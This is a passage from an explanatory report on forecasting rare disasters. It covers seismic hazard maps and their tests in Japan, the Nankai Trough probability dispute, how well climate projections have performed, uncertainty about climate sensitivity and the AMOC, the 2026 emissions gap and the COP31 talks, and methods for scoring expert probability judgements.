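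Suppose a region has ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more. Then a is 6, and the law gives one a year of magnitude 6 or more, one a decade of magnitude 7 or more and one a century of magnitude 8 or more. Under the Poisson model, the chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in 30 years is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%. A seismic network could collect the data for this estimate in ten years without recording an earthquake above magnitude 7. Volcanologists use their curve for super-eruptions in the same way, but with much less data.

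The law does not determine the largest magnitude a region can produce. In this example, a magnitude 9 earthquake occurs every 1,000 years if the region's faults can produce one, and never if they can't. A short record looks much the same in either case. The difference matters because energy rises with magnitude faster than frequency falls, so the few largest earthquakes release most of the energy.

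### How a hazard map is built

Builders need to know how hard the ground will shake at a given site, whichever fault is responsible. Most countries estimate this with probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, a three-part method that C. Allin Cornell published in 1968.

1. Fault data. Geologists map the faults and zones where earthquakes can start, using old earthquakes, trenches dug across faults and GPS measurements of strain.
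2. An earthquake rate model. Each source gets a yearly rate for each magnitude, often from the Gutenberg–Richter law, and a maximum magnitude.
3. A ground-shaking model. For an earthquake of a given size and distance, this gives the range of shaking at the site and the probability of each level.

The yearly rate at which shaking at a site exceeds some level x is then a sum over all the sources:

λ(x) = Σ (rate of earthquakes from the source) × (chance that one of them causes shaking above x)

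If a town has a nearby fault that breaks every 500 years, with a 60% chance each time of shaking the town harder than x, and an offshore fault that breaks every 100 years, with a 10% chance, then the expected rate of shaking harder than x is 0.0012 + 0.001 = 0.0022 times a year. That is a return period of about 455 years, or roughly a 10% chance in 50 years. Many building rules use a return period very close to this, 475 years. Repeating the calculation for thousands of sites gives a hazard map.

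Japan's national map instead fixes the level of shaking and gives the chance of reaching it within 30 years. The level is "6-lower" on the Japanese intensity scale, at which weak wooden houses may lean or collapse. The probability depends heavily on the soil. Within a single area, it ranges from 0.1–3% on firm ground to more than 26% on soft ground, according to *Let's Look at National Seismic Hazard Maps* (2020), a guide from the government body responsible for the map, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion.

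Scientists disagree about many of the inputs, so mapmakers repeat the calculation with many combinations of them and weight the results. Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito (2023), in *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations*, describe a recent Italian model with about 600 combinations. This method accounts for disagreement only among the options that someone thought to include.

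### The coast that broke in 2011

The Pacific plate slides beneath Japan at the Japan Trench, off the Tohoku coast. Official forecasters divided the trench into segments, each capable of an earthquake between magnitude 7 and 8, and assumed the segments would not all break together. They gave the segment off Miyagi prefecture a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within 30 years.

The forecasters were right that an earthquake was likely but badly underestimated its size. On 11 March 2011 five segments broke at once, in a magnitude 9 earthquake that released about 150 times the energy of the one expected off Miyagi. A tsunami typically reaches a height on land of up to about twice the distance the fault slips, and a magnitude 9 earthquake involves far more slip than a magnitude 7.5. The waves went over sea walls 10 metres high, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing. Stein and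 colleagues point out that the 2010 map had given less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years of 6-lower shaking in the area.

The low maximum had a scientific basis. In 1980 Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori compared the largest known earthquake at each of the world's subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another. They found magnitude 9 earthquakes only where the sinking plate was less than 80 million years old and moving faster than 5 centimetres a year. This pattern was plausible because a young plate is warm and buoyant, so it should press harder against the plate above and stick more firmly. The plate off Tohoku is more than 80 million years old, so the pattern implied that a magnitude 9 earthquake would not occur there.

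But the pattern came from a short record. Fewer than one magnitude 9 earthquake occurs per decade worldwide, and seismograms have been good enough to measure one reliably only since about 1950. For most subduction zones, the largest known earthquake was just the largest in a few decades. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake reached magnitude 9.3 where the theory predicted a maximum of about 8, and the correlation disappeared with newer data. By 2008 some researchers argued that many or all subduction zones could produce a magnitude 9 earthquake.

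There was also local evidence. In 2001 Koji Minoura and colleagues described deposits from a huge tsunami that struck the same coast in 869, and GPS measurements showed strain building up much faster than it would if the plates were mostly slipping past each other without causing earthquakes. Mapmakers had not yet included any of this evidence in the map. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion has since acknowledged that it had not properly assessed the possibility of a giant earthquake like the one in 2011.

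The revised maps showed much higher risk in some places. *Upgraded hazard maps show increased seismic risk in eastern Japan* reports that the 30-year chance of intensity 6-lower shaking in Mito rose from about 31% to 62% because the new maps accounted for the aftershocks.

### Do the maps fail too often?

Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, argued in 2011 that Japan should discard its hazard map and the methods behind it. Every earthquake that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had struck a place with a relatively low official probability. Stein and his co-authors added cases from other countries. The faults that broke at Wenchuan in 2008 and in Haiti in 2010 were both in areas mapped as low hazard, largely because there had been little recent seismic activity. In Christchurch, New Zealand, the shaking in 2011 was much stronger than the map had forecast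 for a 10,000-year period.

Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) replied in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard* that the critics had confused where earthquakes occur with how strongly the ground shakes at a site, which is what a hazard map shows. If the map shows the level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, then about a tenth of all sites should exceed that level within 50 years, and a map that was never exceeded would be wrong. Iervolino and colleagues add that shaking in the area around the epicentre of any sizeable earthquake will usually exceed the mapped level, and people judge the map by that area.

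Geller's count is also weaker evidence than it looks, because low-probability places cover so much of the country. If a hundred districts each have a 1% chance of a damaging earthquake and two each have a 30% chance, we should expect more damaging earthquakes in the hundred (1.0 on average) than in the two (0.6). The count also depends on what qualifies as low probability. It includes the 1995 Kobe earthquake, which the Headquarters describes as striking an area of relatively high probability.

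Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) tested the defenders' argument in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*. They simulated many histories of shaking for an area whose earthquake rates they knew exactly, and compared each history with the correct map for those rates. The histories agreed with the map on average but varied widely, and the occasional large earthquake shook the ground much harder than the map showed. Shaking far above the mapped level therefore doesn't prove that a map is bad.

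This defence works less well for Tohoku. An outcome is unlucky if the model included it but gave it a low probability, and the forecasters' model did not include a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku. Mapmakers could also explain away any failure as bad luck. Testing maps against many sites at once avoids this problem.

### Testing the maps

If a hazard map with a return period of T years is correct, shaking should exceed the mapped level at a share of sites equal to 1 − exp(−t/T) over t years. Researchers can compare this with the observed share. Waiting for new earthquakes would take centuries, so most tests use past shaking, reconstructed from accounts of damage.

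In *Validation of the Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Maps for Japan*, Ishikawa, Okumura and colleagues (2011) built probabilistic maps for 30-year periods starting in 1890, 1920, 1950 and 1980, and found them consistent with the shaking that followed.

In *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps* (2016), Edward Brooks, Seth Stein and Bruce Spencer tested the national map and a uniform map, which assigns every place the same hazard, against 510 years of shaking. *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work* (Stein, Brooks and colleagues, 2017) explains why the better map depends on the measure. The uniform map came closer on the share of sites where shaking exceeded the predicted level, because the national map predicts somewhat too much shaking overall. The national map had smaller errors at individual sites, because it puts the strong shaking in roughly the right places.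 Smoothing the national map over distances of up to about 100 kilometres improved it further, which suggests that its fine detail may not be meaningful.

This is evidence against Geller's view that seismologists cannot tell safer parts of Japan from more dangerous ones. However, the shaking record comes from a 2009 paper, so it does not include the 2011 earthquake.

*Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) compiled tests of hazard maps from five places. All the maps had predicted too much shaking.

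| Place | Return period of map (years) | Length of record (years) | Sites expected to exceed the map | Sites that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 475 | 162 | 29% | 6% |
| Japan | 475 | 510 | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal | 475 | 379 | 55% | 7% |
| France | 475 | 507 | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 2,500 | 1,008 | 33% | 3% |

Most of the gap seems to come from how researchers compare the forecasts with historical records. The models forecast ground acceleration, while the records describe effects on people and buildings, so researchers need an equation to convert one into the other. The usual equations work well for typical shaking but overestimate the intensity of above-average shaking, which dominates hazard maps. Correcting this in California removed 40 to 70% of the mismatch. Salditch and colleagues, who include Stein, found no evidence of a systematic fault in the modelling.

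Modern instrument readings avoid the conversion problem but cover only a short period. Iervolino and colleagues pooled readings from 143 Italian stations between 1973 and 2019 to test three rival national maps. The tests could hardly distinguish between them, even though the maps differ by more than 35% for some sites. Politicians and scientists have argued for years over which map to adopt.

The formal tests do not support the claim that hazard maps generally understate the danger. If anything, they suggest that the maps overstate it. But the tests are poor at detecting the kind of error that mattered most in 2011, a maximum magnitude set too low for one stretch of coast, because a few centuries of records may not include an earthquake large enough to reveal it.

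### The Nankai Trough

The Philippine Sea plate slides beneath Japan along the Nankai Trough, south-west of Tokyo. At least nine earthquakes of about magnitude 8 to 9 have occurred there since 684, generally 100 to 150 years apart and most recently in 1944 and 1946. Until September 2025, the official probability of another within 30 years was about 80%, a well-known figure that depended on measurements at a single harbour.

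The forecasters used a "time-predictable" model, in which a fault always breaks at the same level of strain. A large earthquake releases more strain than a small one, so the wait after it is longer. They estimated each earthquake's size from how far it lifted the ground at Murotsu Port on the island of Shikoku. *Is it valid to apply time predictable model*, a critical conference paper, gives the uplift as 1.8 metres in 1707, 1.2 metres in 1854 and 1.15 metres in 1946.

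The earthquake of 1707 caused 1.8 metres of uplift, and the next one came 147 years later, in 1854. That earthquake caused 1.2 metres of uplift and was followed by another after 92 years. Both intervals work out to about 1.2 to 1.3 centimetres of uplift per year of waiting. At that rate, the 1.15 metres of uplift in 1946 would be followed by another earthquake after 88 to 94 years, between about 2034 and 2040.

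To turn a date into a probability, the forecasters assumed a spread of possible intervals around it. If F(t) is the chance that an interval lasts t years or less, and s years have already passed, the chance of an earthquake in the next 30 years is

P = (F(s + 30) − F(s)) ÷ (1 − F(s))

In a Poisson process s cancels out, as it does for super-eruptions worldwide. Here the forecasters used a Brownian passage time (BPT) distribution, which describes strain building steadily, with random disturbances, towards a breaking point. The probability therefore rises with each year that passes without an earthquake. The official figure was 60–70% in 2013, and according to China Daily's *Japan govt panel raises Nankai Trough megaquake probability to 80%* (2025), it had risen in steps to about 80% by January 2025. A Poisson process with an average interval of 90 years would give only 28%, so most of the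 80% came from the assumption that the fault ruptures at fairly regular intervals.

Critics first questioned the model's data, which consist of three measurements and two completed intervals. An error of 20 centimetres in the last uplift would move the expected date by about 16 years. Hashimoto, Ozawa and Kano (2023), in *Reexamination of Uplift at the Murotsu Port based on the Kubono Documents*, re-examined the historical documents behind the measurements. Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?* reports complaints that those documents are ambiguous and that construction work may have altered the ground. The model itself has also performed poorly elsewhere. Harris and Arrowsmith note that the fault at Parkfield had built up enough strain to repeat the 1966 earthquake long before the next one occurred in 2004.

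Japan used the time-predictable model only for the Nankai Trough. For other trenches it applied the BPT distribution to the dates of past earthquakes, without uplift data. This standard method had given a probability of only 10–30% for Nankai in 2013, according to an overview that the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (2025) issued with its revision. The forecasters put that range in the explanatory notes and only the time-predictable model's 60–70% in the main text, although they had not judged either model scientifically better.

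On 26 September 2025 the government's Earthquake Research Committee replaced the 80% estimate with two ranges. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) explains where the ranges came from.

- The committee combined the time-predictable model with the BPT distribution and allowed for errors in the uplift data. This gave "approximately 60–90% or higher".
- The BPT distribution alone, as for other trenches, gave 20–50%.

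The committee says that there is no scientific way to rank the two models, and that merging the ranges into "20–90%" would be a mistake. It puts both in its top danger category, which starts at 26%, although the lower range begins below that. If officials need a single figure, it wants them to stress the higher range, on the principle of "act when in doubt". This may be sensible advice for a coast where the official worst-case toll is 298,000 deaths, but it is based on safety and doesn't show which model is right. Tokyo Weekender quotes the mayor of Shizuoka, Takashi Namba, calling the discrepancy "extremely confusing".

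Critics also allege that forecasters chose the model to protect funding. The choice of model did raise the 2013 figure from 10–30% to 60–70%. The maps also influence spending, since ministries use them to promote the strengthening of schools and to decide which infrastructure projects are most urgent. *Is the Long-Term Probability of the Occurrence of Large Earthquakes* (2022), a review of whether the figure is inflated, places the 2013 report within a wider revision of national earthquake policy. None of this proves that forecasters chose the model for financial reasons. They had used it since 2001 and could have kept it simply because it was established. But publishing only the higher figure in the main text made the suspicion hard to dispel.

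### The official odds in late 2026

The higher Nankai range has remained the headline figure, and *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (South China Morning Post, 2026) gave it as the government's estimate in July. The same month, *Japan's deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported a seabed study of the "locked zone", where the plates stick together and strain builds up. The study found that the zone is much less fixed than scientists had believed, which casts doubt on any model that assumes strain builds up steadily. In November an earthquake in Aichi prefecture injured 24 people and, according to *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* (News On Japan), renewed public concern about Nankai.

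UCERF3, the official USGS forecast for California, covers the San Andreas and the many faults around it. It gives the Los Angeles region a 60% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more within 30 years, according to *Exceedance Probabilities for Large Earthquakes From DIY Local Earthquake Ensemble Nowcasting* (2026). The previous version, from 2007, gave 67%. At a constant rate, 60% in 30 years means one such earthquake about every 33 years on average. The Los Angeles figure is similar to the Nankai one, but it is for a much smaller earthquake on any of the region's faults, so it depends less on knowing when one particular fault will break.

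## Climate change: an accurate forecast of the trend, uncertain extremes and a response that falls short

Climate scientists can check their forecasts much sooner than volcanologists, because the warming is already under way and thermometers record it every year. They published the first projections of global temperature in the early 1970s, when most evidence suggested that the world had recently cooled. The world has since warmed at roughly the projected rate, so climate change is a good test of whether an accurate forecast is enough to make societies prepare. Yet emissions have grown for most of that time.

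### Scoring old projections

A climate projection is a conditional forecast of how much the temperature will rise if people emit a given amount of greenhouse gas. It can be wrong because the modeller misunderstood the climate, or because people emitted more or less than the modeller assumed. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested for these two errors separately. They collected 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 and compared each with the temperatures recorded after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest.

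Their first comparison used only the rate of warming. The second also took account of forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance (in watts per square metre) that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. For each projection, and for the real world, they calculated

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT ÷ ΔF

where ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. TCR stands for transient climate response, roughly the warming at the moment when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled. A model with good physics should get this number right even if its emissions were wrong.

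On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were statistically consistent with observed temperatures, while four projected too much warming and three too little. With the correction for forcing, 14 were consistent. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of its error to that of a forecast of no warming. The average was 0.69, so a typical projection missed the observed trend by about 30%.

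| Projection | Years tested | Score on temperature | Score corrected for forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe and Stouffer, 1993 | 1993–2017 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

(The IPCC is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research.)

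Critics most often cite the 1988 projection, because James Hansen presented it to the US Congress and its "most plausible" scenario gave 54% too much warming. But the forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model projected about 21% too much warming for a given forcing, which matches its corrected score of 0.79.

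The correction did not raise the average score, which stayed at 0.69. Several models from the 1970s had been right partly by luck. They left out the time the ocean takes to absorb heat, which made them warm too quickly, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made them warm too slowly. Correcting for the missing gases exposes the error from leaving out the ocean's delay. It is also easier for a model to count as "consistent" with observations when the record is short and noisy. More persuasively, Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic tendency to overestimate or underestimate warming, whereas the earthquake maps that Salditch and colleagues compared all erred in the same direction.

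### Record warmth since 2023

That evaluation stops at 2017, before the most surprising years. *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that November 2026 was 2.05°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, the first month to reach 2°C in a dataset that begins in 1940. It beat the previous record, from December 2023, by 0.27°C. Much of this is temporary, because a record El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, is adding to the long-term trend. WMO expects El Niño's effects to continue well into 2027 (*State of the climate in 2026*, 2026).

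A fairer comparison with the projections uses only human-caused warming. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts this at 1.37°C in 2025, rising by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate it would reach 1.5°C in about 2030, which is at the early end of the range the IPCC gave in 2018 (2030 to 2052) and close to its revised central estimate from 2021 (the early 2030s).

Specialists disagree about how much warming has sped up from its earlier rate of about 0.2°C per decade. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf put the rate since 2015 at about 0.35°C per decade, according to Space Daily's *The danger now is not only that the planet is warming* (2026). William Ripple and colleagues give 0.36°C since 2010, in an article reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *Seven of 16 planetary vital signs are at record extremes, scientists report* (2026). The highest figure, from a paper discussed by Sinclair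 (2026) in *Big if True*, is 0.40°C for 2011 to 2025. Sinclair treats it with caution because the period begins after a lull in warming and includes the strong El Niño of 2015–16. Sinclair also reports that Hausfather prefers 0.26 to 0.28°C, and that the climate scientist Andrew Dessler wants perhaps 30 years of data before drawing firm conclusions about acceleration.

From 1.37°C, steady warming would bring the world to about 2.0°C in 2050 at the lowest of these rates and 2.4°C at the highest. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* attributes the high rate partly to weaker cooling from aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution that reflect sunlight. Cleaner air can remove that cooling only once, so this part of the acceleration should eventually stop.

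### Why scientists cannot rule out very strong warming

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide once the oceans had finished warming. In 1979 a US panel led by Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C and a "very likely" (90%) range of 2 to 5°C. If the remaining 10% is split evenly between values above and below that range, the chance of more than 5°C is about one in twenty.

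The upper end is harder to pin down than the lower end because of how feedbacks work. Doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C on its own. The warming then adds water vapour to the air, melts reflective ice and changes the clouds, and these changes cause further warming. If f is the strength of all the feedbacks together, the total is

ΔT = 1.2 ÷ (1 − f)

With f at 0.6, this gives 3.0°C of warming. Lowering f to 0.5 reduces the warming by 0.6°C, but raising it to 0.7 adds 1.0°C and raising it to 0.8 adds 3.0°C. Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker pointed out in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (2007) that symmetric uncertainty about f therefore produces lopsided uncertainty about warming, with a long tail towards high values.

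The good record of past projections does little to shorten this tail. Aerosols have offset an unknown part of the warming, so the temperatures of the past fifty years could have come from a sensitive climate with strong aerosol cooling or a less sensitive one with weak cooling. The researchers who evaluated the old models acknowledged on RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, that sensitivity remains uncertain.

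Recent studies disagree about the tail of climate sensitivity as well. Vincent Cooper and colleagues (2024) re-examined the last ice age and narrowed the 90% range to 2.1 to 4.1°C. Hansen and colleagues (2025) argue for about 4.5°C because, in their view, aerosols have hidden more warming than the IPCC assumes. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues (2025) compared climate models with satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, which is the energy it receives minus the energy it sends back to space. Models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C failed to reproduce the rise in the imbalance since 2001. This is evidence against the mildest outcomes, but it does not confirm Hansen's figure, which remains a minority view.

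### The Atlantic overturning circulation

Abrupt changes are even harder to forecast. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north, which keeps north-west Europe mild, and returns cold water south at depth. The water sinks in the far north because it is cold and salty. Rain and melting ice dilute it, so less of it sinks. The circulation then slows and brings less salt north, which makes the water even fresher. Past some threshold, this feedback could shut the circulation down even if the warming stopped.

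Instruments have measured the Atlantic overturning circulation continuously only since 2004, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence or on models. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023) used sea surface temperatures since 1870 as a stand-in for the circulation's strength. A system close to a threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. The Ditlevsens found this pattern and extrapolated it to a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) then showed that the same approach could put the collapse anywhere from 2050 to 8065, depending on the choice of data and assumptions.

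Climate models give less alarming results for this century. The IPCC concluded in 2021, with "medium confidence", that the AMOC would not collapse before 2100. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) subjected 34 models to extreme changes in greenhouse gases and fresh water. The circulation weakened but survived in all of them, because winds around Antarctica kept drawing deep water to the surface. But Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) found that, in runs that continued beyond 2100, the northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of those with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions.

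Those percentages are shares of model runs, not probabilities, since the models share many assumptions and may share the same faults. The two 2025 studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they cover different periods and a very weak circulation can be classed as either survival or shutdown. Scientists trying to forecast an AMOC collapse are in a similar position to the earthquake forecasters at the Japan Trench before 2011. Nobody has measured such a collapse, and the evidence for past ones comes mostly from ice ages, when conditions were very different.

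### Do researchers understate the worst outcomes?

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* that climate scientists tend to be too cautious. Scientists value restraint and fear a reputation for alarmism, so they hold alarming results to a stricter standard than reassuring ones. One of the paper's main examples was sea level. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, which it could not estimate. Many readers took 59 centimetres as the upper limit. In the 2021 report, the likely range for high emissions reached about a metre.

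Later evidence only partly supports them. Hausfather and colleagues found no bias towards low projections of temperature. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) found that the IPCC's 1996 projection gave about 8 centimetres of sea-level rise over 30 years, compared with an observed 9. However, it underestimated the contribution of the ice sheets by about 2 centimetres, which is a modest error so far, but ice sheets are the part of the system that could produce the largest surprises.

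A related criticism is that researchers neglect high warming altogether. In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Florian Jehn and colleagues compared how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming with how likely that level was. The reports mentioned 1.5 and 2°C far more often than their likelihood warranted, and 3°C and above far less often. This was partly because governments had made 1.5 and 2°C their targets and asked the IPCC to report on them. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues called for a research programme on catastrophic outcomes, including mass deaths and the ways climate damage might set off wars or financial crises.

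Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers already overuse extreme scenarios. Thousands of studies rely on RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions. Researchers have often presented it as "business as usual", although it assumes an enormous expansion of coal use. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models, now consider such high emissions implausible.

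Both complaints can be true, because they concern different things. RCP8.5 is a path of emissions, and a researcher may choose it to get a clear signal and then report the effects in 2050, when warming is still near 2°C. Jehn and colleagues counted levels of warming. And warming above 3°C no longer requires an extreme scenario. The UN's estimate for current policies is already 2.8°C by 2100, so a climate only slightly more sensitive than expected would be enough. This favours Kemp's case for studying such outcomes, though with realistic emissions. (How much weight these outcomes deserve in a budget is partly a question of economics.)

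### The emissions gap

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what countries have promised with what their shared temperature goals require. Its 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts global emissions of all greenhouse gases in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024. UNEP says that countries can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. On the best remaining path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

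| Cut in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| To return to 1.5°C with the least overshoot | 18% | 45% |
| To stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| New national pledges, if countries carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |

The gap in 2035 between the pledges and the 1.5°C path is 16 billion tonnes a year. Against the path UNEP used in 2025, it would have been 25 billion. The gap looks smaller because UNEP replaced that path with a less strict one that starts later and peaks higher. The new path also depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, about eight years of emissions at the current rate, and nobody knows whether that is feasible.

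If countries fully delivered their pledges, the world would warm by 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The previous year's estimate was 2.3 to 2.5°C, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*. The estimate for current policies was 2.8°C in both years. Changes of about a tenth of a degree between reports may mean little, because UNEP also updates its methods.

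The response has still had some effect. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, but only 0.8% a year over the past decade. In that decade, 63 countries cut emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, so energy analysts' forecasts of the response were less accurate than climate scientists' forecasts of warming.

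### Money and the Antalya conference

Because some warming is now unavoidable, countries also need to adapt, for example with flood defences and heat warnings. Developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, according to a UNEP report covered in Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). In 2024 they received between $28 billion and $32 billion in international public money, roughly a tenth of that. Governments agreed in 2025 to aim to triple this support, but after inflation that would cover only 20 to 29% of the need. The $305 billion estimate also excludes what private companies will have to spend, which could double it.

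Rich countries have pledged $11.7 billion a year in public funding for emission cuts and adaptation over the next few years, compared with about $40 billion a year before, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). Spending may not fall as far as pledges. Most of the old pledges expired in 2025, and only five countries have announced new ones. The UK is the only major donor among them, though Germany, France and Japan may yet announce new pledges. The target for climate finance from all sources is $300 billion a year by 2035.

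The UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey (COP31), ended two days late on 22 November 2026, without an overall agreement for the first time since 2009. The proposed "Antalya pact" did not mention a move away from fossil fuels. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that more than 130 parties refused to adopt it for this reason, after oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, had blocked any such wording. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, instead blame the European Union for threatening to walk out, and say that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. Neither account is neutral, since the first comes from an EU institution and the second from a network that campaigns on behalf of developing countries.

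The conference did produce smaller results. Countries agreed on 36 agenda items, by the presidency's count, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes several of these outcomes as limited or procedural, and reports that countries did not decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation. Around 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035.

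### Would better forecasts have helped?

Of the three hazards, global warming has the most accurate long-term forecast, yet the response still falls far short of the goals that governments set themselves. This suggests that poor forecasting is not the main reason for inaction. Anne Olhoff, who helped write the UNEP report, says in Shah (2026), *Five Facts You Need To Know*, that "we've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions".

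Some of the early delay may be excusable because the forecasts' accuracy became clear only in hindsight. A politician in 1988 could not have known that Hansen's physics was roughly right, and his best-known scenario ran too warm over the next few decades. People also find gradual change hard to notice. But doubt about the forecasts is a poor excuse for the inadequate pledges made in 2025 and 2026, because governments by then had half a century of results to look at.

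Governments need to know local effects more than global temperature. A finance minister wants to know the damage to one country, and a city planner the height of one flood, but forecasts of these are much less certain. Better local forecasts would probably improve adaptation. They would do less to reduce emissions, because a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. In both accounts of Antalya, the dispute was over fossil fuels and money. The experts who spoke to Carbon Brief about the fall in finance blamed war, tight budgets and the rise of the far right.

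A weak response can also make the forecasts worse. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* warns that political and funding decisions now threaten the ocean and satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance. Myhre and colleagues used these measurements to test climate sensitivity, and without them the chance of very strong warming will be harder to estimate.

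## Expert judgement about events too rare to test

Geologists can estimate how often super-eruptions occur, but they cannot count how often one kills a tenth of humanity, because none has happened since people began to depend on harvests and trade. No industrial society has lived through 4°C of warming either. Somebody therefore has to judge how probable such outcomes are, and governments rely on similar judgements when they draw up national risk registers. Researchers have tried to improve these judgements, but it is hard to tell whether they have succeeded, because a very small probability is almost impossible to check.

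### Scoring a tiny probability

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 per century and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. A century then passes without one. The first expert gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.9999, so the quiet century favours the second expert by a ratio of

0.9999 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.01

which is next to nothing. It would take about 230 quiet centuries in a row to raise the ratio to 10. A single catastrophe would favour the first expert by 100 to 1, but by then it would be too late to prepare.

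Forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 1% chance of happening this century and another gives it 0.01%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.9998, which are almost the same even though the first expert thought the event a hundred times likelier. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, separates them much better, at 4.6 and 9.2. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) recommends the logarithmic score for extreme risks for this reason. But if the century passes without the catastrophe, the logarithmic scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, so neither expert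 is penalised much.

People also tend to look back at forecasts only after a disaster. A forecaster judged this way does best by always predicting disaster. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) cites work by Lerch and colleagues on this "forecaster's dilemma", with the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 as examples.

### Testing the experts on other questions

When an expert's forecast can't be tested, it may still be possible to test the expert on other questions. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method. Each expert answers "seed" questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers, by giving a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over many questions, about 5% of the true values should fall below the range, 5% above it, and 45% on each side of the median within it.

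The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, stray at least as far from those proportions as this expert did. With ten seed questions, an expert who has one true value below the range, one above it and four inside it on each side of the median gets 0.83. An expert with two below, two above and three inside on each side of the median gets 0.10. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the true values by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. In this example, if the ranges were equally narrow, the first expert would get about eight times as much weight as the second.

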